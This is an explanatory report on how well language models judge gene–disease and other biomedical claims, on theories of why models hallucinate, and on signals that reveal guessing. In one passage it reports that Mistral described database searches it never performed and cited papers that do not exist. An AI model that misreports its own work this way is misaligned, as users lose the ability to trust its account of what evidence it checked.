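Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Pairing each gene with just 1,000 diseases gives 20 million pairs, and nobody has written a sentence about most of them. Even where researchers have looked for an association and found none, the result may appear only in a table or not at all.

*RELATE* (2025), a system that extracts relationships from biomedical abstracts, gives some idea of how rare written negatives are. It correctly flagged 77 negated relationships in 2,400 abstracts, or about one for every 31 abstracts. The most common wording was "not associated with", used in 32 of them. The true total is probably higher than 77, because the system may have missed some.

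But texts constantly mention unrelated things together. *ANCHOR-RE* (2026), another extraction system, used two datasets, in which 83% and 68% of the candidate pairs had no relation. A sentence that lists two drugs given to the same patients, for example, doesn't normally add that the drugs don't interact. The model learns to associate the names without any statement that the drugs are unrelated. When researchers only prompted language models to label candidate pairs, the models reported too many relations. A separate verification step reduced the false ones.

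Some databases record negatives. *Pharmacology Knowledge Graphs* (2026) took them from ChEMBL, a database of drugs and their measured effects. It lists 11,433 pairs of an approved drug and a disease in which the drug reached the last stage of trials before approval but was not approved for that disease, and 13,185 pairs that stopped at an earlier stage. It also includes drugs that were inactive when tested against a protein. The laboratory results are the stronger negatives, since a company can abandon a drug for a disease because of cost.

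### Whether this makes models say "yes"

There is only weak evidence that models generally lean towards "yes", although a lean would be plausible because their training text states many relationships and denies very few.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. He put the same questions about legal texts to five models: GPT-4o, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two versions of Llama 3. Some versions of the questions offered two named options ("valid" or "void"), and others asked for a yes or no ("Is this clause valid?"). In English, every model moved towards "no" when asked for a yes or no. GPT-4o chose the named option equivalent to "no" 1,265 times out of 3,394, but answered "no" 2,145 times to the yes-or-no version. Four of the five models also said "no" more often when asked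 whether they *disagreed*, although that answer would mean that they agreed. In German and Polish, Braun found no clear pattern.

Those questions came with the text needed to answer them, so they didn't test recall of facts. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also finds that some models lean strongly to "yes" and others strongly to "no", and this includes current models that write out their reasoning. Gemma 2 2B, which tended to claim that it knew even unfamiliar names, fits the group that leans to "yes".

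Post-training may explain part of this, because developers can teach a model to say "no" however rarely its pretraining text does. Missing text can also count against a claim, because nothing in particular raises the score of "yes" when two names never appear together. The shortage of written negatives should cause the most errors on false pairs whose names *do* appear together, because the model has a link between the names and no statement that denies it. The medical studies are consistent with this, although none of them isolated this effect.

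### False pairs chosen at random

In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 3,000 short medical statements from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical terms and the relations between them. For each true statement, they made three false ones by replacing the last term with a random one of the same type. The models had to answer "true" or "false" without looking anything up.

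The table shows the results, averaged over each model family. The last column applies them to the list of 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true.

| Models | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Right yeses if 5% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (3.5 Turbo, 4o-mini, 4o) | 69% | 88% | 23% |
| Me-LLaMA 13B (medical) | 79% | 85% | 22% |
| Meditron 7B (medical) | 74% | 84% | 20% |
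| Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 78% | 77% | 15% |
| Phi-3 (three models) | 63% | 73% | 11% |
| Ministral 8B | 48% | 79% | 11% |
| Llama 3 (four models) | 39% | 77% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 (three models) | 46% | 63% | 6% |

All but the Claude models were better at rejecting false statements than at accepting true ones, so there was no general lean to "yes" here either. Three-quarters of the statements were false, so always answering "false" would give an overall accuracy of 75%. The Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Phi-3 and Ministral models scored less than that, between 59% and 71%.

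Some of the mistakes involved implausible statements. For example, GPT-4o-mini accepted the statement that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. A few statements labeled false may also have been true, because the researchers checked the random pairs only against their own collection of facts.

Li and colleagues also tested the models' calibration by sorting their answers into 20 bands of probability. Ministral 8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini were too confident in some bands and not confident enough in others. Meditron was too confident between 0.4 and 0.8. Me-LLaMA was the best calibrated, with good agreement above 0.5, but it was too confident below that. The paper shows these results as curves and gives no summary number. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so a newer model needs its own test.

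*How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) found a similar advantage for false items. Its questions describe a change to the chain of effects by which a drug works, such as removing or reversing a link. When models had to recall the chain themselves, all except o3-mini did better on false items than on true ones. One reason may be that many of the false items named a randomly chosen target, which is unlikely to be connected with the drug or the disease in the literature. For questions that added a link, the models did better on the true items, which the researchers had not expected.

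### False pairs that sound plausible

Researchers usually check whether two things are related because something already connects them. For gene G and disease D, that might be a shared biological pathway or a small early study.

*Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used hypotheses closer to this kind, such as "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers". Seventeen came from an analysis of repeat emergency visits by people with diabetes. Clinicians had judged 11 of these to be supported and 6 unsupported. Many of the hypotheses concern conditions such as hypertension, obesity and kidney disease, which often affect the same patients, so their names appear together in many papers whether or not one condition causes the other.

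The eight models were GPT-4o, Llama-4-Maverick, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. Most of them accepted all 11 supported hypotheses. Their specificity was between 0.17 and 0.50, so they rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. Llama-4-Maverick did best, with 14 correct verdicts out of 17. Five models got 12 right, one more than they would have got by always saying yes.

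Six false hypotheses are too few to estimate specificity precisely. For a model that rejected one of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to 64%. The prompt also encouraged a yes by having the model imagine being a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis". And some of the six hypotheses may describe real associations that aren't causal, which would belong on a list of associations.

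GPT-4o appeared to be an exception, with a sensitivity of only 0.54, but its published figures are inconsistent. That sensitivity and its nine correct verdicts imply that it answered yes about nine times. The prompt asked for three papers per yes, which would make about 27, but the study reports 46.

The models' citations were much less reliable than their verdicts. Across all models, 103 of the 369 cited papers (28%) existed, and 67 supported the hypothesis. Gemini Pro cited the most real papers, 28 out of 48. Only 9 of the 103 real papers came with a genuine quotation that supported the claim, and only one came with its exact abstract.

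Mistral gave the correct verdict on 12 hypotheses, but none of the 46 papers it cited existed. A correct yes is therefore no evidence that the model has a source. A description of a search is also no evidence that one took place, because Mistral's output described keyword searches of PubMed, Web of Science and Google Scholar, but its answer to another question was that it retrieved no documents.

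### Relationships that nobody expects

Claims are hardest to judge when the literature offers no guidance. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on such claims. They used data from a trial with 19,435 stroke patients to train statistical models that predict death or dependency, then planted a flaw in some copies of the models. Astra had to examine each copy by requesting predictions for patients it made up. It did not know which copies were flawed, or that any were.

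Astra also had to list every relationship in the model that one would not expect from medical knowledge, such as two symptoms that together raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. For each relationship, Astra gave a probability that it would also hold in patients who joined the trial later. Of the 601 such relationships from the clean models, 68 (11%) held, compared with 6% of random pairs.

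Astra's probabilities did little to separate the 11% from the rest. Their C statistic, the chance that a relationship that held had received a higher probability than one that did not, was 0.66, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the relationship held, 0 if not), was 0.30. Lower is better, so the probabilities did worse than giving every relationship 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

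Astra seems to have understood the statistical models, since it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it was much better at describing what a model had learned from the earlier patients than at telling which parts were noise. A conventional statistical scan of the earlier patients' data produced a shorter list, and 28% of the items on it held.

A relationship that failed to hold may still be real. It counted as holding only if the later data showed it in the stated direction with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, so a real but small effect could easily fail this test. The result comes from one trial and one language model. Astra wrote the probabilities in its output, and they may differ from the token probabilities behind a yes or no.

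### Which relations models judge well

Accuracy on the medical statements of Li and colleagues varied widely with the type of term. It was 95% for proteins and immunologic factors, 93% for clinical drugs and 88% for diagnostic procedures, but 55% for hormones and 41% for signs and symptoms. Always answering "false" would have scored 75%. The difficult groups contained a larger number of rare terms, such as "swallow syncope" (fainting on swallowing), and their terms tended to appear less often in PubMed.

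Models are therefore most useful for well-established relations between common terms, such as whether a familiar drug contains a given ingredient. They can also often rule out pairs that nobody would connect. They do worse with rare terms and unexpected relationships, and probably with causal claims about conditions that often occur together. The 95% for proteins comes from a test with random false pairs, so it is less encouraging for gene G than it may seem. None of these studies gives a separate result for genes and diseases.

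A researcher with a long list of candidate genes can measure the model's performance directly by testing it on known associations and on pairs that large studies have tested and found unrelated, preferably pairs that many papers mention together. The set of unrelated pairs needs to be fairly large. If the model correctly answers no for 90 of 100 such pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity is about 82% to 95%. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and 50 real associations among 1,000 candidates, between about 21% and 49% of its yes answers would be right.

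## Which facts a model can and cannot hold

A test on known associations measures how often a model is right about that kind of claim, but it doesn't explain the errors. Whether more training text or a larger model would remove those errors depends on the kind of fact. A model can correctly compare 572 with 120,523 even if no text compared them, because it can learn the rule for comparing numbers. No rule gives a stranger's birthday, so the model needs training text that states the date and has to retain it.

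Two mathematical theories deal with facts like the birthday. Adam Kalai and several co-authors studied facts that rarely or never appear in the training text. Anxin Guo and Jingwei Li studied facts that a model was trained on but has too little memory to store exactly.

### Patterned and arbitrary facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a fact systematic if it follows from a rule that the training text can teach, and arbitrary if it doesn't. One of their examples of an arbitrary fact is that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A model that has learned English can write such sentences, but nearly all the ones it makes up will be false. The distinction is a matter of degree, because if someone eats the same lunch in the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly say what they ate on a Tuesday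 it never read about.

Models also make mistakes on patterned facts, but these mistakes have a different remedy. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. In the technical paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, Kalai and three co-authors attribute the first result to a poor model for the task. A better model can fix that, but reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the model never read.

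| Claim | Could a model have learned it? |
|---|---|
| 572 is less than 120,523 | Yes, from the rule |
| Einstein's date of birth | Yes, because many texts state it |
| A private person's date of birth | Only if some text, perhaps an obituary, states it and the model retained it |
| An association between a gene and a disease that many papers report | Probably, for the same reason as Einstein's birthday |
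| An association that appears in one row of one table | Possibly, but there is little reason to rely on it |
| An association that nobody has published | No, although related facts may make it more or less likely |

Whether a gene G affects a disease D is partly predictable. Genes that act in the same biological pathway often affect the same diseases, and a model can learn this pattern. It makes some gene-disease pairs more likely than others, but someone still has to measure whether variants of G change the risk of D.

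### From judging statements to producing them

Pretraining doesn't require a base model to judge whether a statement is valid, but OpenAI's researchers proved that a base model that can't separate valid statements from errors must also generate errors. They proved this by turning the model into a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes.

Take a set of plausible statements, consisting of a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. The "Is-It-Valid" test then has four steps:

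1. Draw half of the test statements from the same source as the training text and the other half at random from the errors.
2. Compute the probability that the base model gives to each statement.
3. Accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and otherwise reject it.
4. Count the wrong verdicts.

The theorem connects the result to what the model generates:

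err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| err | The probability that the base model generates an error |
| err_iiv | The share of wrong verdicts in the Is-It-Valid test |
| \|V\| and \|E\| | The number of valid statements and the number of errors |
| δ | A measure of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of text from the training source that these statements make up |

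For example, suppose the set consists of the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model has no information about her. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates and incorrect for the true one, so err_iiv is 50%. The model accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The bound is then 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

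The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model has given that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of false statements accepted can't exceed the total probability the model gives to those accepted. The other mistake is rejecting valid statements. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, valid and false together, about as much total probability as the training source does. Each gets at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest falls on false statements. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

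This reasoning applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, not only to transformers or models trained on next-token prediction. It assumes that the training text contains no false statements. The researchers expect real text, which does contain falsehoods, to produce more errors.

### Facts that appear only once

The Is-It-Valid test is hard to run on a real model because nobody has a complete list of plausible errors. For arbitrary facts, researchers can instead count how often the facts appear in the training data.

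Counting the subjects that appear only once goes back to Alan Turing, who wanted to estimate how much of a distribution a sample has missed. For example, a sample of ten sentences about birthdays might include five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about two private people. Turing's estimate of the probability that the next sentence will be about someone new is the share of sentences whose subject appears exactly once, here 2 out of 10. Removing one sentence and treating it as the next one shows why. Its subject is new to the other nine only if no other sentence is about that person, which is true of two of the ten.

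Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate, and the later paper calls it the singleton rate. It is a share of examples, not people, so the rate in the sample is 20% even though two of the four people appear only once.

A base model that imitates the source of these sentences should devote about 20% of its birthday statements to people it never read about. It has no way to choose among the 365 dates for them, so nearly all of those statements will be wrong. OpenAI's theorem for arbitrary facts makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

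err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the guarantee depends strongly on N:

- For a million examples, err ≥ 20% − 0.5% − 11.8%, or about 8%.
- For a hundred million examples, err ≥ 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%.

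Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. This is because the proof is conservative, and a small model won't necessarily make fewer errors. The researchers also show that an efficient algorithm can produce a calibrated model whose error rate, for a hundred million examples, is at most about 20.1%. The 18% bound is therefore close to the best anyone could prove.

The percentages are shares of questions, so people who come up often count more. Users should expect such a base model to get far more than 18% of questions about obscure people wrong, and almost none about Einstein.

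Kalai and Vempala's original bound guarantees nothing for birthdays, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, which is 82% here. It is informative when falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one, as with descriptions of lunches. The 2025 version also covers questions and "I don't know" answers, which the original left out.

Their paper shows that each type of fact has its own bound and singleton rate. The rate for gene–disease associations could therefore be much higher or lower than the rate for birthdays. A developer could in principle estimate it by counting how many of these associations appear only once in the training text, but users of commercial models rarely have access to that text.

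The theory also doesn't explain some well-known hallucinations, such as invented references. A published paper usually appears in several places, such as its authors' web pages, other papers' reference lists and search indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Yet in the study of medical hypotheses by Ahmed and colleagues, only 28% of the papers the models cited existed. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be responsible, since a model has to store references along with everything else.

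### Why calibration matters

Suppose a base model recalled every birthday it had read and answered "I don't know" about everyone else. It would never state a false date. Its δ would be 20%, because it would put all its probability on answers above the threshold, while those answers would make up only 80% of the training source. The other 20% consists of birthdays the model hasn't seen. This δ reduces the lower bound to zero.

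Calibration here means that the model gives groups of statements about the same total probability as the training source does, not that an assistant's stated confidence matches its accuracy. An assistant that abstains whenever it should is badly calibrated in this sense, because people who write about birthdays rarely write "I don't know".

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Its objective, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log p(text) over the training source, so the loss falls as the model gives real text more probability. If the model gives the accepted statements too much probability in total, multiplying all their probabilities by a number slightly below 1 and rescaling the rest lowers the loss. The researchers show that δ equals the rate at which this change lowers the loss. Once training can no longer lower the loss much through such a simple change, δ must be small.

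Post-training has other objectives. OpenAI's published curves for GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. However, those curves come from a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala note that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration, which is too hard to compute for many models.

### Yes-or-no questions

The birthday result doesn't apply to "Is gene G associated with disease D?". This question has one right and one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the general bound guarantees no minimum error rate. OpenAI's researchers have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain. For two choices, a model's error rate is at least that of the best validity classifier that any choice of weights and threshold could produce from this type of model. This bound reflects limits on what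 the type of model can represent, and we can learn little from it about missing facts.

A model that has no information about the 1,000 candidate claims can answer "no" to all of them, in which case it misses 50 real associations but fabricates none. An open question, such as "Which diseases is gene G associated with?", is closer to the birthday case because it has thousands of wrong answers.

### Experiments with the singleton rate

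Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models whose training data they controlled. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 movie records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, then generated 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

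Then they deliberately made the models less calibrated by counting some training examples more than once. In some cases, repeating about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate. They repeated the experiment on T5 and GPT-2, language models from 2019, using invented biographies. When 5% of T5-small's examples appeared ten times each in the last stage of training, its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

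The trick worked less well on GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition early in training reduced hallucinations by 8% to 10%, but repetition at the end increased them. Even a 10% reduction may be of little use to someone checking a claim, because the study counted false statements in text that the model wrote freely. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become biased towards the repeated facts. If it mostly produces the facts it gets right most often, it will make fewer false statements without becoming more accurate about gene G.

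### Two extensions from 2026

Giving up calibration does not prevent hallucination if the model still makes new statements. *Innovation* proves this for arbitrary facts, using the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training text. Suppose this is 20%, and at most one in 10,000 unseen statements is true. With a probability of 99%, at least 19.8% of the model's output is then false. It doesn't help to spread the 20% over many statements or concentrate it on one, because nearly all unseen statements are false and the model has no basis for picking the true ones.

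The proof assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which doesn't hold for arithmetic or most scientific claims. The paper's main experiment is also very different from fact-checking. It used simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and counted an output as a hallucination if a judge thought it couldn't be a review.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with one that suits gene G better. They suppose that some unseen statements form a frontier, where existing knowledge makes a claim plausible without settling it. If each claim on the frontier has a 5% chance of being true, a model that proposes such claims should produce 19 false ones for every true one. If the chance is 50%, it should produce one false claim for every true one. So a model that makes discoveries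 on this frontier also has to produce falsehoods, and the ratio depends on how much the existing evidence reveals.

The researchers tested this on gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, two models with public weights. In one task, the models proposed the chemical formula of a material with given properties. In the other, they looked for the one change to a DNA sequence that would give it a specified activity in three types of cell. Models trained on data with more singletons found more of the correct answers in both tasks. For materials, the researchers also counted wrong answers that were absent from the training data. These also increased with more singletons when the test items came from the same database snapshot as the training items.

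The trend persisted when the researchers held the number of different chemical systems (the sets of elements that make up the materials) fixed, so that number doesn't explain the result. The trend disappeared when they trained on the same data for three or five rounds, which also worsened calibration. A singleton in these experiments was a chemical system or a type of DNA sequence that appeared once, which is broader than a single fact. The researchers counted only exact matches as discoveries, so some of the answers they counted as wrong may have been good.

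For someone checking a list of genes, a model's suggestions can therefore be worth testing even if most are false, but they would be unreliable as conclusions.

### Memory as a limit

None of this explains why a model would get a fact wrong after reading it many times. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on missing facts. They assume a closed world, in which every claim outside a fixed list of facts is false. The model has seen the whole list in training and only has to recognise which claims are on it, a task computer scientists call membership testing.

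The tester receives a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be on the list. An exact copy of the list would make this trivial, but it takes up memory. Guo and Li prove how much memory is necessary when facts are rare among plausible claims:

bits per fact = KL(scores of facts ‖ scores of non-facts)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are. Here it compares the scores that facts receive with the scores that non-facts receive. It is the average, over the facts, of the base-2 logarithm of a score's probability among facts divided by its probability among non-facts. A tester that separates facts from non-facts more sharply has a larger divergence and needs more memory. The theorem gives the minimum memory for a required level of accuracy, and some tester can come arbitrarily close to that minimum.

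The simplest case is a filter, a data structure that returns only yes or no. Suppose it accepts every fact and a share ε of the non-facts, which is its false-positive rate. It then needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. The table shows the results for a field in which one in 10,000 plausible claims is a fact.

| False-positive rate | Bits per fact | False claims accepted for each fact |
|---|---|---|
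| 10% | 3.3 | About 1,000 |
| 1% | 6.6 | About 100 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | About 10 |
| 0 (an exact list) | 14.7 | None |

Each tenfold reduction in false positives requires another 3.3 bits per fact. If 2,000 of the 20 million gene-disease pairs in the earlier example were true, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would also accept about 200,000 false ones. As true pairs become rarer, the number of bits per fact needed to store an exact list grows without limit.

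A filter can also save memory by rejecting some facts. With 6.6 bits per fact, rejecting 10% of the facts can lower the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.4%. A similarly cautious model produces fewer false statements but answers "no" or "I don't know" to more true claims. Reducing both problems requires more memory.

### Why the errors are confident

Guo and Li show how a system with too little memory to hold every fact can minimise log-loss, the usual measure for probability estimates, which heavily penalises confident errors. The best strategy is to give every fact the same high score, most non-facts a score of 0, and the remaining non-facts exactly the same score as the facts. Giving doubtful claims an intermediate score, such as 30%, is less efficient.

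For instance, a tester might assign 95% confidence to every fact and to 1% of non-facts. This again requires log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, per fact.

A simplified filter helps explain why. For each fact, it stores one of 100 possible short codes, computed from the fact's wording, rather than the fact itself. Each new claim points to one stored code, and the filter accepts the claim if its own code matches. Facts always match, but a false claim also matches by coincidence 1% of the time, and nothing in the memory then distinguishes it from a fact.

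A model can save memory only by giving some non-facts the same score as the facts. Giving other non-facts a score of 30% would add to the loss without saving any memory. A threshold can't remove these confident errors, because any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts the non-facts that share their score.

This result describes the best possible tester, and real networks may fall short of it in ways that leave useful signs of doubt. To test how closely trained models follow the theory, Guo and Li trained small transformers, with between 8,767 and 33,085 weights, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some of the non-facts scored in the same high range as the facts. The separation between the two groups corresponded to about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates.

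The match was less close when training put little weight on the facts, because the scores of both groups spread out. With more weight on the facts, the networks recognised more of them but also accepted more false strings and stored less information per fact. Guo and Li conclude that training should emphasise rejecting false claims.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion weights, on either 10,000 random identification numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had realistic publisher codes. Across twelve runs, the results were 14% to 22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining made the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

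These models learned from labelled true and false examples, which is very different from learning from papers. The memory limit of a commercial model is also unknown. Recording exactly which 2,000 of 20 million gene–disease pairs are associated would take about 29,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, roughly 8,000 weights could hold that list, a tiny part of a model with billions. Guo and Li respond that the usable memory for any one family of facts can be much smaller than the total. Language and reasoning need the same weights and do more to reduce the training loss, and removing the last few errors about rare facts takes a lot of memory for little gain.

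This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to apply to gene G. The theory predicts how errors depend on the memory a model uses for such facts, and nobody has measured that amount.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The two theories start from different assumptions, so their conclusions about inevitability differ as well.

| | Missing facts (OpenAI) | Limited memory (Guo and Li) |
|---|---|---|
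| Source of the errors | The training text doesn't contain the answer | The model can't store every answer exactly |
| Unseen claims | Some are true, but the model can't tell which | All count as false |
| Training examples | Valid statements only | True and false claims with labels |
| Main condition | The model is calibrated to the training source | Memory is limited, and facts are rare among plausible claims |
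| Facts that many texts state | No reason for errors | Errors are possible |
| Ways to avoid false statements | Abstain, which breaks calibration | Add memory or reject more facts |

OpenAI's researchers conclude, against the common view, that hallucinations are inevitable only for calibrated base models. As a counterexample, they describe a system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator to give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else.

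Guo and Li's theorem doesn't contradict this, but it shows that the example assumes the system has enough memory to recognise which questions are in its database. The system needs to recognise them to say "I don't know" in the right places. A small database is easy to store exactly, but a system with too little memory for its database must either accept some false claims or decline questions that it should have answered. Declining every question would always avoid false statements, but it would make the system useless.

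Guo and Li mention other papers that attribute hallucinations to the fact that no computer program can solve every problem. This limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but it doesn't force the model to guess. For example, a model that can't decrypt a message can respond that it can't.

These results leave open the possibility of an assistant that never hallucinates, but they rule out some combinations of abilities. For example, a model can't imitate its training source faithfully while never stating a falsehood, and a model with too little memory can't recognise every fact while rejecting every false claim.

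### Assistants that can search

Neither theory predicts the error rate of a finished assistant. The 18% figure for birthdays applies to a calibrated base model. Post-training can make a model abstain far more often, although grading that rewards guessing discourages abstaining. Guo and Li's figures likewise apply to what a model stores in its weights.

With a search tool, the model no longer needs to hold the fact in its weights. Guo and Li point out that retrieval acts as an external memory, which removes the limit in their theorem. Retrieving a single paper that reports an association between gene G and disease D could be enough, even if the training text never mentioned the association.

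But the theorems don't cover whether the search finds that paper, whether the model reads it correctly or whether the paper is right. They apply again when the search returns nothing useful and the model answers from its weights anyway.

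## How to tell whether an answer is a guess

When a model answers from its weights, a guess looks the same as a recalled fact. The user needs some other signal to tell them apart, and the signals available depend on the user's access to the model. Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is. Asking the same question many times is tedious by hand but easy through a programming interface. Reading the activity inside the network requires the weights, which the companies behind most commercial models don't release.

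A useful signal makes false answers look more suspicious than correct ones. Researchers measure this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. The C statistic used for GPT-6 Astra's probabilities in the stroke study is the same measure.

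A well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. A model that assigns a 5% probability to each of the 1,000 candidate claims about genes is perfectly calibrated, because 50 of them are true. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its probabilities don't help identify the 50 true claims.

### Asking for a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage along with the answer. A variant is to put the model's answer in a new prompt, ask whether it is true, and use the probability the model assigns to "true" as the confidence. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues studied this kind of self-evaluation in 2022. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the underlying ability self-knowledge, meaning that a model can recognise what it knows and what it doesn't.

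Post-training can weaken calibration, as it did on the multiple-choice test that OpenAI ran on GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. That test measured token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a percentage that the model writes out is accurate. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviews work from 2023 and 2024 and concludes that even the best models of the time often expressed a confidence that didn't match their accuracy. The problem persisted in 2026, when Astra gave poor probabilities in the stroke study, though its task was unusually hard. Calibration also differs between models, so there is no general rule for converting a stated 90% into the actual chance that an answer is correct.

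A researcher can measure how often claims are true when a model states a given confidence in them, for one model and one type of claim. Suppose the model rates 200 claims that large studies have settled, 100 true and 100 false. It rates 40 of them as about 90% likely to be true, and 24 of those 40 are true. On this test, a stated 90% then means about a 60% chance of being true, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 45% to 74%.

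This 60% doesn't apply to a list where true claims are rare. In the test, 24 of the 100 true claims and 16 of the 100 false ones got a 90%, so true claims were 1.5 times as likely to get it. Only 50 of the 1,000 candidates on the list are true, so the odds that a candidate is true are 1 to 19 before anyone asks the model. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 19, which is a probability of about 7%. This assumes that the model gives a 90% to true and false candidates at about the same rates as in the test.

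A model's stated confidence is least useful when a common association causes the error. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* found that such an association can also raise that confidence.

### Repeating the question

The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai revealed that it was guessing by contradicting itself. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed this idea into a measurement, semantic entropy, in a 2024 paper. It takes three steps:

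1. Ask the same question several times, for example ten, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The temperature must be high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group. "Breast cancer" and "cancer" don't, because having cancer doesn't imply having breast cancer.
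3. Compute the entropy from each group's share of the answers:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups.

| How ten answers divide | Sum | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 0 |
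| 8 and 2 | 0.179 + 0.322 | 0.50 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 | 1.28 |
| All different | 10 × 0.230 | 2.30 |

The second step matters because a model can word one answer in many ways. Without it, ten phrasings of "Paris" would count as ten different answers and produce the maximum of 2.30.

For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of the answers is at most 0.69 nats, which occurs when they split evenly. Agreement between runs is also weak evidence. A model with a 95% chance of saying "yes" each time will say it in all ten runs about 60% of the time, so ten matching answers don't reliably distinguish it from a model with a 99.9% chance. If a model replies with a single word, repeating the question only estimates the token probability. Repetition adds more information if the model writes out its reasoning.

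Repeating a question can expose some guesses. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) reports on a study led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University, which asked ChatGPT to judge each of more than 700 claims ten times with the same prompt. For several claims, five answers were "true" and five were "false". About 80% of all answers were correct. The "D" refers to a score of 60%, which is adjusted for guessing. Random answers would be 50% correct, and ChatGPT gained 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points.

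An open question about gene G can reveal more than a yes-or-no question, because invented details can differ between runs in many ways. The researcher could ask which variant of the gene is involved, or whether it raises or lowers the risk of disease D. But if the details differ, that doesn't show the association is false, since a model can correctly say whether an association exists and make up the rest, as Mistral did with its citations.

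High entropy can also be a false alarm. If gene G is associated with 20 diseases and a question asks for one, ten runs can give ten different answers that are all correct. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that measures of uncertainty correlate with text length, which can distort tests of how well those measures work.

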